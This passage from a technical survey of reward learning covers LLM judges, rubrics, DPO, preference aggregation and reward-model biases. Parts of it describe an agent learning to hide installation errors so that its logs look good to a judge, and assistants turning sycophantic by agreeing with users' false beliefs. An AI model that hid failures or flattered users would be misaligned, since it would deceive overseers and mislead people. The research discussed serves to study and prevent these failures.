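Small judges may not be worth the extra computation. The best 8-billion-parameter reward model in the comparison, which outputs only a score, averaged 68.7%, well ahead of the new 7-billion-parameter judge. The 32-billion-parameter judge averaged 73.0%, slightly ahead of a 70-billion-parameter reward model at 71.8%. The training method may matter too. A judge that Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained to imitate annotators' written justifications scored 88.1% on RewardBench, while a version trained to give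 only the verdict scored 90.0%.

### Rubrics and checklists

A rubric breaks the judgment into smaller questions. In Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, each prompt has its own list of criteria, and a judge model can mark each one as met or not met. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

r(x, y) = Σ wⱼ · cⱼ(x, y) / Σ wⱼ

Here cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. With a single criterion that a program can check, this is the same as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

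Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and criteria for avoiding likely mistakes 0.9. An invented rubric for the Suez question could have an essential criterion (gives 1869), a mistake to avoid (states a false date) and an optional criterion (mentions de Lesseps). The short answer would score 1.9 out of 2.2, or 0.86. "I don't know" would score 0.41 for avoiding a false date, and the long answer would score 0.14 for mentioning de Lesseps. The person asking would presumably want this ranking, and the judge model can grade the answers without having learned the date, because the rubric supplies it.

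Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall rating from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than the fixed weighted sum, which they found could be brittle. They used several kinds of reward to train a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions, then tested it on 1,000 held-out prompts from HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The judge gave one overall rating in every case:

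| What the judge saw besides the question and answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that an AI wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that an AI wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The test favours rubrics somewhat, because HealthBench also grades with rubrics and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing. A separate experiment on science questions provides some independent support. In it, rubrics gave a relative gain of up to 7% over ratings without a rubric on a multiple-choice test.

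*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using instructions that a program can check, such as a required number of bullet points or a forbidden word. For training, one language model wrote a checklist for each of about 56,000 prompts, and another answered yes or no to each item. The reward was the share of items marked yes, and the program was used only to grade the final policy. Training on this reward raised the policy's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 73.9% to 85.0%. Training with the program itself raised it to 88.9%, so the checklists achieved about three-quarters of that gain.

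Marking checklist items separately helps because some of the judge's errors cancel out. If the errors on different items are independent, the variance of the average over K items is at most 1/(4K), compared with up to 1/4 for a single yes-or-no verdict. The drawback is that an answer that meets two requirements out of three earns two-thirds of the reward, even though it fails the request as a whole. Checklists seem to help most when the judge is weak. Dash and colleagues found that they beat single verdicts by 84.2% to 80.8% with a 20-billion-parameter judge, but single verdicts did slightly better with a 120-billion-parameter judge, at 85.6% to 85.0%.

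Better checklists also led to higher scores. With the smaller judge and a shorter training run, the score was 75.1% for checklists written by the untrained policy, 82.4% for those written by the stronger model DeepSeek-R1, and 85.9% for lists of the true requirements.

The choice of judge also matters, even with a good rubric. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained the same model with the same medical rubrics but five different judges. The resulting HealthBench scores ranged from 0.296 to 0.339, compared with 0.257 before training. Averaging the ratings of two judges gave 0.307, between the scores from using each alone. Ignoring the answers on which those two judges disagreed most, about 5% of the total, raised the score to 0.347.

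Another option is to compare the policy's answers with one another on each rubric item. *MatrixReward* (2026) reports that a method of this kind averaged 63.0 on four benchmarks, compared with 56.1 for a method that scores each answer separately and 57.4 for one that adjusts the weights of the rubric items. Rubrics can be useful even when a program can check the final answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in mathematical reasoning, which a check of the final answer would miss.

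### Labels from an AI applying written principles

A language model can also replace the human judge in the standard pipeline. Developers give it a written principle, such as "choose the answer that doesn't present a guess as a fact", along with a prompt and two answers, and ask which answer fits the principle better. Its choices become preference data for an ordinary reward model. Anthropic's 2022 work on Constitutional AI popularized this approach as a way to train models to be harmless with far fewer human labels. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes it as using only weak human supervision, in the form of a text rubric.

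AI labels are cheap, and the principles are open to inspection, so developers can revise a principle and relabel the data without retraining annotators. The approach replaces the annotators' errors with the model's. A labeling model that has wrongly learned that the canal opened in 1859 would choose the long answer and could cite the principle in support. The approach also still depends indirectly on human feedback, because developers have usually trained the labeling model on it.

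AI judges do better with more specific guidance. Gunjal and colleagues tested judge models on pairs of answers, one approved by medical practitioners and the other a deliberately altered version of it. Judges of every size were better at picking the approved answer when they had a rubric for the particular question, and small judges improved most. A general principle gives a judge less guidance, but it also covers questions that have no rubric.

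### From choices to a policy without a reward model

All these designs produce a reward, and reinforcement learning then searches for a policy that does well on it. DPO skips both steps and trains the policy directly on preference data. Rafailov and colleagues derived it from the KL-penalised objective introduced earlier. For a single prompt x, that objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y | x) · [r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))]

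where the sum runs over all possible answers y. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result, that the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The normalising constant Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) over all answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this policy is best, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

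r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Substituting this into the objective makes the terms in π₀ cancel, which leaves

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*. The objective is therefore highest at π*.

With two possible answers, A and B, the formula is easiest to read as odds:

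π*(A | x) / π*(B | x) = [π₀(A | x) / π₀(B | x)] · exp((r(x, A) − r(x, B)) / β)

A small reward advantage can shift the policy moderately or almost completely, depending on β. Suppose A starts with probability 0.2 and B with 0.8, and A's reward is higher by 1. A's starting odds against B are 0.25. With β at 1, the advantage multiplies these odds by e, or about 2.72, to give 0.68, so A's probability rises to about 0.40. With β at 0.1, it multiplies them by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and A's probability rises to 0.9998.

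The formula doesn't give developers a practical way to compute the best policy, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. DPO gets around this by using the Bradley–Terry model, which needs only the difference between two rewards. For a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻ to the same prompt, both rewards contain β log Z(x), so it cancels:

r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) = β log(π*(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π*(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x))

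The last step is to put this difference into the Bradley–Terry loss, with the policy in training, π, in place of the unknown π*:

L(π) = −(1/n) Σ log σ(β log(π(yᵢ⁺ | xᵢ) / π₀(yᵢ⁺ | xᵢ)) − β log(π(yᵢ⁻ | xᵢ) / π₀(yᵢ⁻ | xᵢ)))

This loss depends only on the probabilities that the two models assign to answers already in the dataset, so training requires no new answers from the policy and no separate network to score them. The quantity β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) acts as the reward, which explains the paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". Rafailov and colleagues prove that this form can represent any reward function, up to a term that depends only on the prompt, provided that the starting model gives every answer nonzero probability.

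In the two-answer example, DPO directly produces the same policy as fitting a reward model and then optimizing against it. Suppose 73% of judges choose A. A Bradley–Terry reward model would score A higher by 1, and the best policy for that reward, with β at 1, gives A a probability of about 0.40. With DPO, π starts equal to π₀, so the predicted share of judges choosing A is 50%. Training raises A's probability until the predicted share is 73%, which happens when A's probability is about 0.40. Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, more strongly when the policy's implied reward ranks them wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

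DPO and reinforcement learning agree exactly only if the Bradley–Terry model holds, the data is sufficient and training reaches the optimum, so they may differ in practice. When only one judge has labeled each pair, the best-fitting gap between the two answers' rewards is infinite. DPO then keeps pushing the rejected answer's probability toward zero relative to the chosen one's, whatever the value of β. Raheja and Pochhi describe a variant, identity preference optimisation, that avoids this by aiming for a fixed gap.

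The loss also depends only on how the two probabilities change relative to each other. If the probability of the chosen answer falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and that of the rejected answer falls from 0.8 to 0.1, the loss decreases, even though the policy now usually gives some other answer that no judge has seen.

All of these designs still use someone's judgment as a proxy for what people want. DPO trains the policy directly on the judges' choices, including their mistakes, without a reward model. If 73% of hurried judges prefer the long Suez answer to the short one, DPO makes the long answer's wrong date more likely. The invented rubric penalised that date only because its writer knew the right one, and an AI labeler applies principles that someone chose.

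## Where a person's choice departs from what the person wants

A reward model that perfectly predicted every judge's choices would reproduce the judges' mistakes. It would also miss whatever a choice between two answers can't express.

### Agreement and importance

Suppose 60% of people gain 1 from getting answer A instead of answer B, and the other 40% lose 10. If the judges are a fair sample of these people and each picks the answer that is better for them, A wins 60% of the comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry fit scores it 0.4 above B. Yet getting A instead of B leaves people worse off by 3.4 on average (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4). The fit would be the same whether each person in the minority lost 1 or 1,000.

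*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a more realistic version. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' choices. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This slightly helps the majority, but poorer students lose information they need to work out how to afford college. Income is an example of hidden context, the researchers' term for anything that affects the judges' choices but isn't part of the reward model's input.

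Replacing Bradley–Terry with a better formula wouldn't solve this. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always rank answers by average benefit from such choices alone, even with unlimited data. Numerical ratings of benefit would be enough in principle, because a least-squares fit to them recovers the average, but in practice ratings are less reliable. Ziegler and colleagues switched to comparisons because, in early trials, good labelers often gave different numbers to the same samples, and the scores drifted during training as labelers got used to the policy's new output.

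Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a reward fitted to comparisons ranks answers by average benefit if individual departures from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every answer. The Pell Grant example breaks this condition because the grant's value varies far more among students than the value of ordinary advice does.

Noisy choices can also carry some information about how much the outcome matters to each judge. In the first example, suppose each judge's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, so that people make fewer mistakes when they have more at stake. The majority then choose A 73% of the time and the minority almost never do, so A wins only 44% of comparisons and the fitted reward correctly ranks B first. This works only if errors become rarer as the stakes rise.

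One advantage of ignoring intensity is that a few people with extreme preferences can't dominate the result. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to such a group could be dangerous.

### The voting rule inside the fit

Pooling the choices of people who disagree amounts to holding a vote, and the training loss determines the voting rule. Suppose that 60% of judges rank three answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons against both B and C. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, for an average of 70%. If all pairs appear equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives B a reward 0.31 higher than A's, and A a reward 1.24 higher than C's. It predicts that 58% of judges would choose B over A, although only 40% do.

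An answer's average share of wins against the others is called its Borda count, after a long-established voting rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fit always ranks answers by Borda count when every pair appears equally often. The reason is that training stops when the upward and downward pushes on each score cancel. For each answer a, this means that

Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ P(a chosen over b)

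where both sums run over all the other answers b. The left side is the number of wins that the model predicts for a, and the right side is the number it actually gets. Answers with higher scores have more predicted wins, so they must also have more actual wins.

If the developers never collect answer C, only the 60–40 comparison between A and B remains, and the fit puts A first. Including C reverses the order of A and B, even though nobody ranks C first and nobody has changed their mind about the other two. In RLHF, the answers in the data are usually whatever the models happened to produce, so a batch of weak answers could decide which of two good ones gets the higher score. The number of comparisons for each pair also matters because, as Pukdee and colleagues showed, the fit weights each pair by how often it appears.

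The fit can be wrong even when the majority is right about every pair. Suppose the 60% value A, B and C at 10, 1 and 0, and the 40% value them at 0, 2 and 1. The averages are 6, 1.4 and 0.4. A has the highest average and wins a majority against both B and C, but the fit still puts B first.

A voting rule also gives people a reason to vote tactically. If the 60% pretend to prefer C to B, B's average share of wins falls from 70% to 40%, and A comes first with 60%. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which annotators changed their answers when they believed the answers would shape a learning system. Some overrode their own judgment to teach the system a norm they favoured.

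Reinforcement learning can then turn a narrow majority into near unanimity. Suppose A and B are the only answers and start out equally likely. With the KL penalty's weight β at 1, the best policy gives A 60% of the time, matching the judges. With β at 0.1, it gives A 98% of the time. In the extreme case, a policy trained without a penalty always gives the top-scoring answer. Raheja and Pochhi call this preference collapse, because minority preferences disappear from the output.

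### Cycles and pairwise preference models

A group can have circular preferences even if every member is consistent. Suppose three equal groups of judges rank three answers, from best to worst, as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two-thirds of the judges then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. As with the earlier Suez cycle, the best fit gives all three answers the same score.

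A consistent judge can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so consistent judges can't produce majorities that average more than 67%. The 70% Suez cycle would need at least 10% of the judges to have circular preferences of their own. Raheja and Pochhi explain that such preferences arise when different qualities decide different comparisons. A judge might choose one answer over a second for its accuracy, the second over a third for its clarity, and the third over the first for its tone.

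One reply is to give up single scores. A pairwise preference model takes two answers together and predicts which one a judge would choose, so it can represent a cycle. Since there is no longer a score to maximise, training needs a new goal. Raheja and Pochhi describe Nash learning from human feedback, which treats the problem as a game between two policies and looks for a policy π* that no other policy beats more than half the time:

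P(π* beats π) ≥ ½ for every policy π

In the cycle above, the solution is to give each answer a third of the time. A policy that always gave A would lose to C two times in three. In the 60–40 example with three answers, the solution is to always give A, whether or not C is in the data, so the method also stops a weak answer from changing the winner. But it still counts judges without weighing how much each stands to gain or lose. In the first example it would choose A, which leaves people worse off by 3.4 on average.

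Social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences, starts with conditions, or axioms, that a rule should meet. One is that an answer that wins a majority against every other answer should come first. The Bradley–Terry fit breaks this condition in the 60–40 example, but Nash learning meets it. Another is that adding C should never reverse the order of A and B. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule for turning arbitrary individual rankings into a group ranking can meet this second condition while also respecting unanimous preferences and not making one person a dictator.

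*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) covers social choice and axiom-based aggregation in a chapter on RLHF. The axioms make the choice of voting rule explicit, but a developer still has to decide which axioms matter most.

### What a split vote can mean

A 60–40 split, like an even one, might come from two groups with opposite tastes, or from judges who are unsure or indifferent but have to pick an answer. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) models a judge's real response as a preference for the first answer, a preference for the second, or neither, and the labeling form turns "neither" into one of the other two. If the data are anonymous choices between two answers, no statistical method can distinguish these kinds of disagreement. This fits with the earlier result that such choices can't reveal which types of judge a population contains.

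Asking each judge the same question twice can help distinguish settled disagreement between judges from inconsistency in each judge's choices. If the judges belong to two groups with settled preferences, each judge will give the same answer both times. If every judge independently picks A with a probability of 60% each time, the two answers will match 52% of the time.

Developers can't solve the problem just by removing careless annotators. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measures how much each annotator's responses varied within a theme in the PluriHarms dataset and compares this with a random baseline for the same person. Most annotators were more consistent than chance, but consistency varied gradually from person to person, and no separate group of bad annotators stood out.

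Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a range of scores instead of one. In one version, the scores of an answer follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, and

P(A chosen over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A's mean is 1 above B's, the model predicts that A wins 92% of the time when both standard deviations are 0.5, but only 64% when both are 2. The method infers an answer's spread from its results against many other answers. It needs the assumed shape of the distribution to do so, which is how it gets round the limits on what anonymous choices reveal.

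They tested the idea on a dataset from Anthropic in which some judges chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The reward model wasn't told which instruction applied. Differences between the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for a model trained only on helpfulness labels, 77% for one trained only on harmlessness labels, and 53% for one trained on both. The lower figure indicated that the combined labels depended on information the model didn't have.

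The researchers then used jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of these prompts. A distributional model that judged each answer pessimistically, by the low end of its range of scores, did so for 13%, but it was slightly less accurate at judging helpfulness (66% compared with 68%). The researchers tested only the reward models and did not train a policy on them. Pessimism can also penalise an answer whose scores vary because it helps a minority a great deal.

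Raheja and Pochhi also mention a form of DPO that models several groups of annotators at once. As noted earlier, anonymous preference pairs are not enough to identify the groups reliably. Developers must also either decide how much weight to give each group or give different groups different answers.

### Judges who see only part of what happened

The hurried judge in the Suez example could have looked up the date, but sometimes a judge can't see what matters, for instance when a model has searched the web or run commands in the background. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this case by assuming that judges form beliefs about what happened from what they can see, then compare behaviours by the value they expect given those beliefs. Training therefore rewards behaviour that looks good to the judge.

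In one example, an AI agent installs software, and the judge sees only a log. The agent can attempt a difficult installation normally, attempt it while suppressing error messages, or skip it. If the log shows nothing about the installation, the judge can't tell whether it failed with its errors hidden or was skipped.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the installation works half the time. A success is worth 6, a failure −5 and skipping 0, and hiding errors subtracts 1 whether or not the installation works. If the log shows a success, the judge assumes that no errors were hidden. If the log is empty, the judge thinks there is a 10% chance that the installation failed and the errors were hidden.

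| What the agent does | True average value | Average value as it looks to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Installs with a normal log | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −0.6 |

Training on this judge's choices teaches the agent to hide errors, the worst of the three. That would change only if the judge thought a silent log was more than 83% likely to conceal a failure.

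Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. A policy shows it if, compared with the truly best policy, it looks better to the judge and the judge overestimates it more on average. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive.

The second failure they predict is overjustification, in which a policy gives up real value to stop the judge underestimating it. In their example, a successful installation normally leaves no trace in the log. A suspicious judge may take this to mean the agent skipped the work, so the agent learns to produce a long log that the judge would rather not read. They compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work was done, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

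They prove that at least one of these failures must occur whenever training on the judge's choices leads to a policy that isn't truly the best, and the truly best policy isn't the one that looks best. The theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what the judge sees. The proof rests on a simple identity:

J_obs(π) = J(π) + E⁺(π) − E⁻(π)

Here J is the policy's true average value, J_obs is its average value as the judge sees it, E⁺ is the average overestimate and E⁻ is the average underestimate. The trained policy has a higher J_obs than the best policy but a lower J, so its E⁺ must be higher (deceptive inflation) or its E⁻ must be lower (overjustification). The same argument applies to DPO, because it learns from the same choices.

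Developers could respond by modelling what the judge believes. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated judges whose beliefs they knew exactly. In four test cases, ordinary reward learning never found the best behaviour, while a version that accounted for the judge's beliefs found it in three, one of which they attributed to luck.

The method can fail because different values can lead to the same choices. In the first installation example, a successful log looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so no one can tell from the choices how much the judge would mind the suppression. In the second example, the choices contain enough information, so small mistakes about the judge's beliefs cause only small mistakes about the judge's values. Real judges' beliefs are much harder to specify than those of simulated judges. Other options are to inspect some cases fully or, if developers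 can find a way to get truthful answers, to let judges question the model about what it did.

### Judging decisions or outcomes

Even a judge who sees everything may not judge in the way the reward model assumes. In tasks with many steps, reward learning usually assumes that people compare two clips of behaviour by adding up the rewards within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people often judge how good the decisions in each clip were instead.

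In one example, a clip ends with a car speeding towards a brick wall it hasn't yet hit. In another clip, a car escapes a crash that seemed almost certain, with only a scrape. Adding up rewards favours the first clip, because that car has lost nothing so far and the second has lost a little, but most people would presumably choose the second. Buying a winning lottery ticket, by contrast, is a poor decision with a good outcome.

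Knox and colleagues model such choices with regret, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable results, it is

regret = V(start) − [rewards in the clip + V(end)]

where V is the most reward that the agent could still collect from a given position. Let the scrape cost 1 and the crash 50. The first car starts safe, with V at 0, and ends with a crash unavoidable, with V at −50, so its regret is 50. The second starts with V at −1, loses 1 and ends with V at 0, so its regret is zero. The chance of choosing one clip over another is then σ of the difference in regret, as in the Bradley–Terry model but with regret in place of reward.

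Knox and colleagues collected choices from online workers about a simulated delivery vehicle. Regret predicted the choices better than summed rewards did, and the rewards learned with the regret model tended to produce better policies. The model assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which is less likely in fields they don't know well. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people choose by regret but the learning method treats their choices as based on summed reward. The method then learns how much worse each action is than the best one available, and uses that as the reward.

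The distinction matters little for most language models. When a whole answer counts as one action and nothing follows it, the answer's regret is the best possible reward minus its own reward. Comparing two answers cancels the best possible reward and leaves the ordinary difference in rewards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect the distinction to matter more as developers train language models on longer tasks, where a judge might compare two unfinished attempts.

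The researchers also propose changing how people choose, so that their choices fit the model the learning method assumes. In experiments with many-step tasks, people followed either model closely when the researchers showed them the relevant totals or trained them to apply the model. Showing the totals isn't practical outside an experiment, because it requires already knowing the reward. Changing only the wording of the question had a significant effect in some settings but not others. When people had to apply their training to a new task, their choices no longer fitted either model, possibly because they were tired.

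### Copied summaries and the judge's reasons

In the summarisation experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, described earlier, the labels seemed to depart from what the researchers wanted. The trained model copied whole sentences 71% of the time when summarising Reddit posts and 98% of the time when summarising news articles. Labelers preferred its summaries to the human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. They slightly preferred summaries that just copied the first three sentences to the model's.

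The researchers published their own ratings of the summaries only for accuracy, not for overall quality, and copying did best. They judged 26 of 30 copied Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 copied news summaries accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained by supervised fine-tuning. Because the labelers preferred copying to human writing, the researchers concluded that the labelers were judging something other than the quality the researchers had in mind.

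Other figures support this, though not conclusively. Two of the researchers picked the same Reddit summary out of four about 61% of the time. A researcher and a labeler agreed 46% of the time according to one part of the paper and 38% according to another. Guessing would produce 25% agreement.

The labelers may have valued accuracy above everything else and chosen well, or they may have used copying as a shortcut, as the researchers suspected. Both explanations fit the same choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this kind of ambiguity is general. They describe a person's behaviour as the product of a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes:

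behaviour = p(R)

An observer sees only the behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward R, some planner would produce that behaviour given R, even if it is only a planner that ignores R and always behaves that way. A judge who chose the long Suez answer, with its wrong date, might want the truth and have failed to check. The judge might also want long answers, or even false dates, and have chosen perfectly. Observing the judge for longer doesn't show which explanation is right, because each can be extended to fit whatever the judge does next.

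Scientists often deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the wants and the planner together. Some of the simplest explanations are absurd, such as that people want nothing and just behave as they do, or that they want to do exactly what they do. Any sensible explanation also has an opposite that is about equally simple, in which the person wants the reverse and plans in reverse. Part of the argument is informal, because program length depends on the programming language.

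Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring wants from behaviour requires assumptions about human error that behaviour alone can't supply. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that errors are random and become rarer as the difference in value between the answers grows. Under that assumption, a mistake that most judges make counts as something they want. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, and suggest building such shared judgments into the learning method. For example, a developer could assume that judges who have looked up the date choose better than those who haven't, and give the first group's labels more weight.

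Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend treating labels as answers to a survey, which depend on the question and the form as well as on the person's preferences. Ziegler and colleagues suggested changing the question in future work by asking labelers to describe or correct what is wrong with a summary. Two people may disagree about which problem is most serious, but each can often see that the other has found a real one.

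## What reward models mistake for quality

Even if judges always chose well, a reward model could learn to reward the wrong feature. Suppose the judges always pick the more accurate of two answers, and the more accurate answer is also the longer one in 70% of the training pairs. A reward model that can detect length but not accuracy fits these choices best by scoring the longer answer 0.85 higher, because that gap predicts a 70% chance of winning. It then gives the same bonus to the long Suez answer, even though its date is wrong.

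The bonus for length carries over from one kind of prompt to another because a reward model uses the same parameters for all of them. Each comparison that a longer answer wins tends to raise the weight on length. To learn that length improves an essay but not an answer to a question that asks for a date, the model needs internal features that combine length with the kind of question, and enough pairs in which the longer answer lost. Real reward models can partly judge accuracy, so the weight on length depends on how much length helps predict people's choices beyond what accuracy already predicts.

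A bias in the judges can produce the same bonus. If they pick the longer of two equally accurate answers 70% of the time, the fitted reward model again scores the longer one 0.85 higher. Here the reward model has learned the judges' choices correctly, whereas in the first case it found a shortcut that no judge used. To tell the two apart, researchers can change one feature of an answer, keep everything else the same, and show both versions to the judges and the reward model. If the score changes but the judges have no preference, the reward model is using a shortcut. If the judges' choices shift as much as the score predicts, the reward model has learned their bias.

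### Length and formatting

Stiennon and colleagues ran a test close to this one on their summaries of Reddit posts. They asked labelers to improve summaries with minimal edits, then checked how often other people and the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model favoured the edited version:

| Improving edits | People | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| All | 84.1% | 82.8% |
| Those that made the summary shorter | 76.4% | 62.6% |

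People were also less likely to favour an improved summary when the edit had made it shorter, perhaps because they liked longer summaries or because those improvements were less obvious. But the rate at which they favoured the improved summary fell by only 8 points, compared with 20 for the reward model, so people's own tastes explain less than half of the reward model's bias.

The policy trained with human feedback learned to write longer summaries, and length differences explained about a third of its advantage over supervised fine-tuning at 6.7 billion parameters. When Stiennon and colleagues controlled for length, the rate at which labelers preferred its summaries to the Reddit users' own fell by about 5 points, to about 65%. Some of the extra length may have been useful, since a longer summary can cover more of the post.

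Formatting can also bias a reward model's scores. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) covers biases toward paragraph breaks, exclamation marks (as in "Sure!") and bold text, and measures each by counting the relevant characters. A policy can add any of these features to an answer without improving it.

Benchmarks can contain similar patterns, which makes shortcuts harder to notice. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a search for surface features that predict the labels in RewardBench 2. In the part that tests whether a reward model can spot off-topic answers, nine of the ten features that best predicted rejection didn't depend on particular words, and most of those nine concerned length or formatting. In the safety part, an apologetic refusal almost perfectly predicted that an answer was the chosen one. The search found no such pattern in the part on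 precise instructions.

Newer reward models can have the opposite bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics, where a longer answer can be just as correct. For each question they prepared an incorrect answer, a correct answer of similar length (171 words on average) and a wordier version of the correct answer (477 words). An unbiased reward model would score each correct version above the incorrect answer equally often.

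None of the five did. An older model, built on DeBERTa, could not tell correct answers from incorrect ones of about the same length, but it usually scored the correct answer higher once it was wordier. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, penalised the wordy version and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above it. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also reports a pronounced bias against longer answers in ordinary reward models tested on mathematics. Reward models in 2026 can therefore be biased for or against long answers. Some would penalise the long Suez answer, which is the right result for that question but would be wrong for one that needed a full explanation.

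### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for example by agreeing with a mistaken belief. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five AI assistants they tested. When users suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions when users challenged its answers.

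To see whether people prefer answers that match the user's beliefs, the researchers analyzed 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these features predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6%. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, but truthfulness also helped an answer win. The analysis depends on GPT-4's labels, and a feature missing from the list could account for part of the effect.

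Sharma and colleagues tested Claude 2's reward model on 266 common misconceptions. In each case, a user states the misconception and asks for a comment. For example, a user might say that the Suez Canal opened in 1859. The researchers compared a persuasive answer that agreed with the user against two truthful ones, a bare correction and a correction that explained the mistake. The reward model scored the agreeing answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

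The 95% figure probably overstates how much the reward model favors agreement. The agreeing answer had other advantages, because the team had picked it as the best of 4,096 samples according to another reward model and compared it with a correction that gave no details. The 45% figure comes from a fairer comparison, although that one also used an answer selected to be convincing.

Five crowd-workers without internet access also compared each pair of answers, one agreeing with a misconception and the other correcting it with an explanation. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They didn't hold the misconceptions, so flattery is unlikely to explain their mistakes. More likely, they couldn't tell which answer was true, like the judges described earlier who see only part of what happened.

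Claude 2's reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Using it for best-of-n sampling reduced two forms, including repeating a user's mistakes, but the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2 increased both this repetition and biased feedback on users' work. When the researchers added a request for truthful answers to the conversations being scored, best-of-n sampling gave consistently less sycophantic answers than it did with the ordinary scores, so the reward model evidently had information about truth that those scores didn't fully use.

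### How optimisation amplifies sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain when training increases agreement with a false belief. Their starting point is the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which weights answers by exp(r/β). Suppose every answer either agrees with the user's false belief or corrects it, and the starting model agrees with probability p. Training then changes that probability by

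p · (1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z, where Z = p · m₁ + (1 − p) · m₀

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the starting model's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its correcting answers. Agreement becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

In an invented example, a user wrongly says that the canal opened in 1859, and the starting model agrees 30% of the time. If agreeing answers score 1, correcting answers score 0 and β is 1, training raises the rate of agreement to 54%. If the starting model had agreed only 1% of the time, the rate would rise to just under 3%, so training does less harm to a model that already corrects the date almost every time.

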